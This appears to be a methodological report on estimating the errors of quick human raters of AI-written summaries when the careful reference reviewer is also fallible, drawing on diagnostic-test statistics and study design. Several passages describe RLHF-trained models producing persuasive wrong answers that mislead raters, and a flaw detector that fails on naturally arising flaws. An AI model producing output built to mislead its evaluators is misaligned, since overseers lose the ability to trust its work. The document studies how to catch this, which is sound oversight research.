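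Now suppose that two summaries of a lease both give the correct notice period. One is four lines long, and the other fills a page and cites a clause for every statement. The quick rater prefers the short one, and a lawyer, after an hour, prefers the long one. Checking the lease can't show which summary is better.

The lawyer asks two colleagues, who also prefer the long version. All three were trained to want citations, so their agreement may come from that training. Three tenants then read both versions with as much time as they like, and all three choose the short one. The reviewers agree within each group but differ between groups, as one would expect if lawyers and tenants want different things from a summary.

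Grossman and Cormack showed 11 volunteers, mostly well-known lawyers and judges, 25 drawings of the letter T and asked which were taller than they were wide, without a ruler. The volunteers gave nine different sets of answers and scored between 48% and 96%. A ruler would have settled every case, so their disagreement didn't mean the answer was a matter of opinion. Agreement was also weak evidence of accuracy, since two of the volunteers agreed on all 25 letters and were both wrong about nine of them.

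Finally, the lawyer explains to the quick rater that the short summary has no clause numbers, which a tenant would need in a dispute. If the rater says she hadn't thought of disputes and now prefers the long summary, she had overlooked something that matters by her own standard. But she might accept the lawyer's point and still prefer the short one, because most tenants only want to know when to give notice. The disagreement is then about what a summary is for.

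A rater's acceptance of an argument is easy to misread, because people also accept bad arguments. Participants who heard from a single AI adviser in Carro and colleagues' experiment abandoned right answers about as often as wrong ones. To check for this, researchers can include items the rater is known to have judged correctly, and show an equally well-written argument against those verdicts. If raters give up 80% of their wrong verdicts and 10% of their right ones, their acceptance is evidence that a verdict was wrong. If the figures are 80% and 75%, they are mostly going along with whatever argument they are shown. On matters of taste, where no verdict is known to be right, researchers can argue against both choices. If supporters of the long version switch as readily as supporters of the short one, neither group had much of a preference to begin with.

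Behaviour is better evidence than agreement. The buyers in Liang and colleagues' experiment could return the item once they knew whether it met their requirement, so they could show whether they still stood by their choice without admitting a mistake to anyone.

Many disagreements contain both kinds of question. A disagreement about which answer is better may include one dispute about a date and another about length, and the rater may be wrong about the date but entitled to her view of the length. Asking for separate verdicts on accuracy and presentation keeps her view of the length from being thrown out because she got the date wrong. Even a dispute over presentation can be partly factual. The lawyer may say that the long summary is safer because tenants who read it will give notice on time. Researchers could test this by giving each version to 100 tenants for thirty seconds and then asking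 them for the last day on which they can give notice. If more readers of the short version get it right, the lawyer is the one who is mistaken.

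## How can a fallible long review still measure the errors of quick raters?

Researchers can use a long review that sometimes errs to measure quick raters' mistakes if they also know how often the long reviewer is wrong and how often both people make the same mistake on the same item. When the two give opposite yes-or-no verdicts on a matter of fact, exactly one of them is wrong, but when they agree, both may be wrong, and comparing their verdicts won't reveal it. These shared errors are harder to measure than the long reviewer's overall error rate, and they distort the results more.

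### From agreement to accuracy

Suppose the quick rater is right with probability $a$ and the long reviewer, whose verdict is the reference standard, is right with probability $b$. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by the other any more likely. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is

$$A = ab + (1-a)(1-b), \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad a = \frac{A + b - 1}{2b - 1}$$

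If $b = 0.925$, the ceiling that Michael and colleagues estimated for their debate judges, and a quick rater is right 75% of the time, the rater and the reference standard agree on 71.25% of items. Treating the reference standard as perfect would put the quick rater's accuracy almost four points too low, but the formula recovers the 75%. Epidemiologists correct screening test results in the same way. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) warns that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and gives the adjustments needed.

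A small mistake about $b$ changes the result only slightly. The formula would give 77% if researchers believed that the long reviewer was right 90% of the time, and 74% if they believed 95%.

Shared errors distort the estimate much more. If the quick rater is also wrong on every item that the long reviewer gets wrong, they are both right on 75% of items and both wrong on 7.5%, so they agree on 82.5%. The formula then gives the quick rater an accuracy of 88%, which is 13 points too high and further from the truth than the raw agreement rate.

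Researchers can set limits on a quick rater's accuracy even if they don't know how often the rater and the long review are wrong on the same items. If 7.5% of the long review's verdicts are wrong, correcting them would change the rater's score by at most 7.5 points. A rater who agrees with the long review 82.5% of the time is therefore between 75% and 90% accurate.

### False approvals can look too common or too rare

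The false approval rate is more easily distorted by the long reviewer's errors, because it depends on a smaller group of items and the reviewer decides which items belong to it. If 300 of 1,000 answers are wrong, for example, the rate should be based on those 300, but it is based on whichever answers the reviewer marks wrong.

| | Wrong answers (300) | Right answers (700) |
|---|---|---|
| Quick rater approves | 120 | 630 |
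| Long reviewer approves | 30 | 665 |

The quick rater approves 120 of the 300 wrong answers, a false approval rate of 40%. But researchers who have only the long reviewer's verdicts as a reference will count the quick rater's approvals among the 305 answers that the long reviewer rejected, 35 of which are right.

If the errors are independent, the quick rater approves 40% of the 270 wrong answers in that group and 90% of the 35 right ones:

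$$\frac{0.4 \times 270 + 0.9 \times 35}{305} = \frac{139.5}{305} = 45.7\%$$

The measured rate is too high because most of the 35 sound answers count as false approvals. Medical researchers saw the same effect when they scored a computer's diagnoses against a physician's and assumed the physician was always right.

If the errors are fully shared, the quick rater approves all 30 wrong answers that the long reviewer missed, and rejects all 35 right answers that the long reviewer rejected. Only 90 approvals remain in the group:

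$$\frac{120 - 30}{305} = 29.5\%$$

The measured rate is now too low, because the flaws that both people missed are not counted. The two people make the same number of mistakes in both cases, so the 16-point difference in the result comes only from the overlap between their mistakes.

### When both people get worse together

Comparing two versions of a model cancels out a constant bias, but the bias won't be constant if training also makes the answers harder for the long reviewer to judge. Suppose the new version still gives 300 wrong answers, but these are more persuasive, and errors are still fully shared.

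| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers the quick rater approves | 120 | 180 |
| Wrong answers the long reviewer approves | 30 | 75 |
| True false approval rate | 40% | 60% |
| Measured false approval rate | 90/305 = 29.5% | 105/260 = 40.4% |

The true rate rises by 20 points and the measured rate by about 11. If the long reviewer's misses rose to 116 instead of 75, the measured rate would fall slightly, and the company would conclude that its raters had improved.

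RLHF makes this kind of change more likely because it favours flaws that hurried raters miss, and careful reviewers will miss some of those too. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check a few outputs may not notice the problem, since they can be misled like anyone else. Their experiment avoided this danger because its gold labels came from people who had never seen the model's arguments, and its unit tests existed before the model wrote its programs. A reviewer who reads the model's answer can still be misled by it, even in a long review.

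Their programming results also suggest that raters' errors overlap heavily. Two raters' verdicts had a correlation of 0.63 with each other, but raters' verdicts had a correlation of only 0.49 with the full set of tests. If the raters' errors had been independent, their verdicts would have been correlated only through the truth, at about $0.49^2 = 0.24$. Part of the excess may come from nearly correct programs that convinced everyone, but approving those was still an error by the study's standard. All of these raters had ten minutes, so we can't tell from these figures how many errors a long reviewer would have shared with them.

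### Estimating error rates when nobody is certainly right

Medical statisticians have worked on this problem for decades because many diseases have no perfect test. They treat the truth as unknown and estimate the error rates that best explain the pattern of agreement among tests.

Two reviewers and one batch of items do not provide enough data to estimate the reviewers' error rates. Each reviewer has two error rates, one for approving wrong items and one for rejecting right ones, and the share of wrong items is also unknown. That makes five unknowns, while a table of who approved what has only three independent numbers. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) adds a second batch with a different share of wrong items. If the error rates are the same in both batches, there are six unknowns and six independent numbers, so the equations can be solved. They have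 two mirror-image solutions, one in which the reviewers are mostly right and one in which they are mostly wrong, so researchers must assume that the long review is better than chance.

Their example compares two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test, using data from 555 people in an American school district and 1,322 in a sanatorium study. In the school district, 18 people tested positive on Mantoux, and 4 of them tested negative on Tine. If Mantoux were perfect, Tine would have missed 22% of cases. The miss rate estimated from the equations is only 3.1%, which implies that most of the four were healthy people whom Mantoux had wrongly flagged. Disagreements came mostly from false alarms in the school district, where almost everyone was healthy, and mostly from missed cases in the sanatorium, where about 72% had the disease.

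Both tests measure a reaction in the skin of the arm, so they may well be wrong about the same people. Hui and Walter's example of reasonably independent tests is an X-ray and a blood test. Still, when the sanatorium researchers tried both skin tests on 362 patients with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis, the miss rates were close to the estimates. All 362 were ill, so this check could not measure false alarms.

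A company could use two sets of AI answers in the same way, but the method needs sets that differ greatly in their share of wrong answers and barely at all in the raters' error rates. A model's answers before and after RLHF would therefore be a poor choice. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, RLHF barely changed the share of wrong answers but greatly changed the raters' error rates.

With three or more reviewers, a single batch is enough. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's error rates even when nobody knows the true answers. Their data included five anaesthetists' ratings of patients' fitness for surgery. In the yes-or-no case, the method begins with a provisional truth, such as the majority verdict, and scores each reviewer against it. It then uses those scores to calculate how likely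 each item is to be wrong:

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{verdicts}) = \frac{\pi \prod_m P(v_m \mid \text{wrong})}{\pi \prod_m P(v_m \mid \text{wrong}) + (1-\pi)\prod_m P(v_m \mid \text{right})}$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of wrong items and $v_m$ is the verdict of reviewer $m$. The new probabilities replace the provisional truth, and the two steps repeat until the figures stop changing.

Suppose two quick raters approve an answer and a long reviewer rejects it, and all three have the error rates from the 1,000 answers above. The chance of this pattern is $0.4 \times 0.4 \times 0.9$ if the answer is wrong and $0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.05$ if it is right. With 30% of answers wrong, this one has a 60% chance of being wrong, even though a majority vote would pass it.

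*Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) applies the same kind of model to three experts who read chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers. Measured against the majority verdict, the readers missed 14%, 25% and 16% of the men with a thickened lung lining. The model estimates that they missed 24%, 36% and 25%. The majority verdict understates each reader's errors, partly because each reader helped to decide it. But the model's estimates are very uncertain, with standard errors of 11 to 17 percentage points, because so few of the men had the condition.

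Researchers now use these models to combine the verdicts of AI systems. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends Dawid and Skene's method when several models label the same items and each may have its own bias. It also describes an extension, GLAD, in which the chance of a correct label depends on the annotator's ability $\alpha$ and the item's easiness $\beta$:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha\beta}}$$

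When $\beta$ is close to zero, everyone is guessing, so this model can allow for items that are hard for everybody. A persuasive wrong answer is harder to handle because it leads most annotators to the same wrong verdict, and without any known answers their agreement makes the item look easy.

### What shared errors do to the estimates

The basic versions of these methods assume that, once we know whether an item is right or wrong, one reviewer's verdict gives no further information about another's. Suppose this is false in the example with two approvals and one rejection, and the two quick raters always make the same mistakes. The second approval then adds no information, and the probability that the answer is wrong is 77%. The method gives 60% because it counts the same evidence twice.

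Reviewers' errors usually overlap in a way that makes them look more accurate than they are. Walter and Irwig point out that clinicians with similar training tend to misclassify the same patients. The extra agreement counts as evidence of accuracy in the model, so the estimates of their error rates are too low. Shared errors can also make a third person look less accurate than they are. The second X-ray reader had the highest estimated error rates, but Walter and Irwig note that the other two may have shared errors.

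The 1,000 answers show how far off Hui and Walter's equations can be. Suppose the overlap is halfway between independent and fully shared errors, and two large batches have different shares of wrong answers.

| | True rate | Estimate from the equations |
|---|---|---|
| Quick rater approves a wrong answer | 40% | 37% |
| Long reviewer approves a wrong answer | 10% | 4% |
| Long reviewer rejects a right answer | 5% | 1% |

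The estimate for the quick rater is tolerable, but the estimate for the long reviewer makes them seem far more reliable than they are. Researchers would get no warning of this error, because the model has as many unknowns as data points and therefore fits the data perfectly.

Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, measured such effects with simulated patients whose true condition they knew. Each set had 500 patients with results from five tests. Four were blood tests, which in some scenarios tended to be wrong about the same patients. The fifth, a laboratory culture, made errors independently of the blood tests and almost never gave a false alarm, but it missed 35% of infections.

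Treating the culture as perfect made the blood tests' false alarm rates look 10 to 20 percentage points higher than they were, and the 95% intervals for those rates never contained the true value in any scenario. Treating all five tests as fallible but independent worked much better for the blood tests. But when the blood tests shared errors on infected patients, the interval for the culture's false alarm rate contained the true value in only 8% of simulations, because the model overestimated that rate even though the culture was the one test whose errors were independent. In the same way, four quick raters who share errors could make a careful long reviewer look unreliable.

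Statisticians can add terms for shared errors, but each term is another unknown. With three reviewers and one batch, the basic model already uses all the available information, so the data no longer determine a single answer once terms are added, as Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021) describe in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*. More reviewers help, but researchers still need to know whose errors overlap. In *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026) found large improvements over the model that assumes independent errors when they specified which tests were related. They also report that common statistical checks for finding related tests are unreliable. When they included every possible pair and used the model to find the related ones, the calculation often failed to settle on an answer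 if the pattern of overlap was complex.

For ratings of AI output, then, the information about shared errors has to come from the design of the study.

### Crossing time, access and expertise

Suppose a company wants to know how well its raters judge AI-written summaries of long leases. It can vary time (3 minutes or up to 60), source access (with or without the lease) and expertise (general raters or property lawyers), which gives eight conditions. It leaves the pay scheme, the number of reviewers and the wording of the question unchanged within each group. People in every condition judge the same summaries, so the company can see whether an hour helps more with the lease than without it:

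$$\text{interaction} = (F_{60,\text{lease}} - F_{3,\text{lease}}) - (F_{60,\text{none}} - F_{3,\text{none}})$$

Here $F$ is the false approval rate. In the invented lease example at the start, the interaction is $-45$ points for forty-page leases and zero for one-page leases.

A computer should assign time and access at random for each summary. Researchers can't randomly assign legal expertise, so comparisons between general raters and lawyers will always include other differences, such as pay and motivation. Each person should work in all four combinations of time and access, so that differences in skill affect each combination about equally. They should see each summary only once, except when they give staged verdicts.

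In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), which tests AI systems that carry out social science research, the same three experts judged all 280 outputs without knowing which version of the system had produced them, so a change of reviewers couldn't explain any difference between versions. But a blind spot shared by all three would affect all 280 verdicts, and their moderate agreement (average kappa of 0.67) is no evidence against one.

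### Staged verdicts and a group without a first verdict

The company can also find the verdict change rate by collecting verdicts from the same person at several stages, as Evans and colleagues did. A general rater could judge a summary after 3 minutes without the lease, again after 3 minutes with it, and finally after up to 60 more minutes.

Reviewers who give verdicts along the way may stick to their first answer, so a separate, randomly chosen group should get the same material and time but give only a final verdict. If the first group's final verdicts are right 72% of the time and the second group's 84%, sticking to earlier verdicts probably explains much of the difference. With 100 summaries per group, a gap of less than about 11 points could easily be chance.

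The rating screen should also hide earlier verdicts. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, secretly swapped which text people had said they preferred, and people failed to notice 91% of the swaps. If people accept choices they never made, seeing their actual earlier verdict could easily influence them. Wu's participants were comparing unfamiliar texts, though, and someone who has found the notice period in a lease may hold their own verdict more firmly.

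### Items with known answers

The company can use items with known answers to see directly which mistakes quick raters and long reviewers share. Suppose it mixes in 40 wrong summaries whose faults it is sure of. The quick raters approve 16 of them and the lawyers approve 4. If the errors were independent, the quick raters would also have approved one or two of those 4. If they approved all 4, the probability of such a complete overlap by chance would be

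$$\binom{16}{4} \Big/ \binom{40}{4} \approx 2\%$$

That is fairly good evidence of shared errors. An overlap of 3 out of 4 would not be, because chance alone would produce at least that much overlap about 17% of the time. A company that wants to measure partial overlap needs several hundred such items.

Planted faults may be easier to spot than natural ones, for software as well as for people. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that uses a model's internal activity to identify flawed programs. It had almost perfectly identified those from a model deliberately trained to write them, but it did little or no better than guessing on those that arose from ordinary RLHF.

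The company can get round this for leases by writing them itself, choosing the notice periods, and having the model summarise them. It then knows the correct notice periods, and any mistakes in the summaries are still the model's own. The leases need to be as long and badly organised as real ones, or reviewers will find the notice clause too easily.

The known answers must also stay hidden. In *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), an author checked an automated reviewer's verdicts using files whose name endings revealed the correct answers. The author reported not noticing this, and agreement was very high (kappa = 0.933). The paper gives this result less weight than an independent annotator's, and its later studies used file names that did not reveal the answers.

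### Second reviews at random

Checking only the disagreements can never reveal a shared error, though it does focus on cases where at least one person must be wrong. Walter's *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity When Disease Confirmation Is Limited* describes a similar practice in medicine, where doctors usually confirm a diagnosis only after a positive test.

With fully shared errors, the quick rater and the long reviewer both approve 660 of the 1,000 answers before training, and 30 of those (4.5%) are wrong. After training, they both approve 705, and 75 (10.6%) are wrong. A second long reviewer can detect that rise by checking a random sample of the jointly approved answers, but the sample has to be large. Fifty answers would contain only two or three errors before training and about five afterwards, too small a difference to rely on.

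The second reviewer should not see earlier verdicts and should work differently from the first. One lawyer might read the summary and then look for its claims in the lease, while another lists the lease's main terms before reading the summary. Two such reviews are closer to the X-ray and the blood test than two reviews that follow the same routine.

### When to stop and what to record

A long review needs a stopping rule, because reviewers without one may stop too early. A lawyer reviewing a lease, for example, could be required to continue until they have checked every item on a fixed list and recorded a clause for each. The maximum time should come from a pilot. Parrish and colleagues set their five-minute limit by adding the time within which three-quarters of their pilot judges had read the arguments to the time within which three-quarters had consulted the story. The limit for a long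 review should be more generous, so that reviewers hardly ever have to give a verdict because time has run out.

Reviewers also need permission to leave an item unsettled. Several judges in Parrish and colleagues' study avoided abstaining because they disliked looking indecisive or thought the task required a choice. The researchers had to tell them that frequent abstentions wouldn't disqualify them.

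The company should also fix the number of items in advance. If it checks the results every week and stops as soon as the difference looks significant, it will eventually mistake a chance difference for a real one.

For every verdict, the company should record the minutes spent, the pages opened, the searches and tests run, and any use of AI. AI use matters because two people who consult the same chatbot will share its errors. Wen and colleagues disabled copying so that their programmers couldn't paste code into ChatGPT, and during training they had removed some people whose answers looked like ChatGPT's. A company that allows AI help should at least give the quick raters and the long reviewers different systems.

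### What such a study would cost

The budget below assumes 200 summaries. Sixty have known answers, and 40 of those 60 summaries are wrong. General raters earn $20 an hour, about what Parrish and colleagues' freelance writers earned, and lawyers earn $150. Every long review takes the full hour.

| Verdicts | Number | Minutes each | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| General raters, quick, without lease | 200 | 3 | $200 |
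| General raters, quick, with lease | 200 | 3 | $200 |
| General raters, long, without lease | 200 | 60 | $4,000 |
| General raters, long, with lease | 200 | 60 | $4,000 |
| Lawyers, quick, without lease | 200 | 3 | $1,500 |
| Lawyers, quick, with lease | 200 | 3 | $1,500 |
| Lawyers, long, without lease | 50 | 60 | $7,500 |
| Lawyers, long, with lease (reference standard) | 200 | 60 | $30,000 |
| Second lawyer, random sample | 50 | 60 | $7,500 |
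| General raters, staged verdicts | 100 | 66 | $2,200 |
| General raters, final verdict only | 100 | 66 | $2,200 |
| Total | 1,700 | | $60,800 |

This pays for 640 hours of general raters' time and 320 hours of lawyers' time. It leaves out recruitment, training, software and writing the leases. The lawyers account for 79% of the cost, and the reference standard alone accounts for almost half. If 100 of the 200 summaries are wrong, the margin of error on a false approval rate of 40% is still about plus or minus 10 points.

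Quick ratings cost so little that paying more for them hardly matters. Wen and colleagues paid $3 for a correct three-minute verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. At $3 each, the general raters' 400 quick verdicts would cost $1,200 instead of $400. A study can pay for accuracy only on items with known answers, but raters who can't identify those items have a reason to be careful with all of them.

The mix of many quick verdicts and a few long ones that Evans and colleagues proposed can make a fixed budget go further when the aim is to estimate what share of a model's summaries are wrong. Suppose the company has $n$ long reviews of randomly chosen summaries and $N$ quick ratings, which include ratings of those same summaries, and the two kinds of verdict have a correlation of $\rho$. Using the quick ratings to adjust the estimate makes it about as precise as one from

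$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\dfrac{1-\rho^2}{n} + \dfrac{\rho^2}{N}}$$

long reviews. With the quick rater's error rates from the 1,000 answers and a long reviewer who is always right, $\rho^2$ is 0.28. Adding 5,000 quick ratings at $1 each to 200 long reviews then gives the precision of about 274 long reviews. Buying the other 74 from lawyers would cost $11,100, so the quick ratings save about $6,000. They reduce only random error, however, and do nothing about flaws that the lawyers miss.

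A company with less money should first drop the lawyers' long reviews without the lease, because nobody would use those verdicts as a reference standard. This saves $7,500. It could then cut the general raters' long reviews without the lease, though it would no longer know whether extra time helps those raters only when they have the lease. It should cut the second reviews and the items with known answers last, because without them it can't tell whether a low false approval rate means that its raters are good or that its lawyers miss the same flaws.
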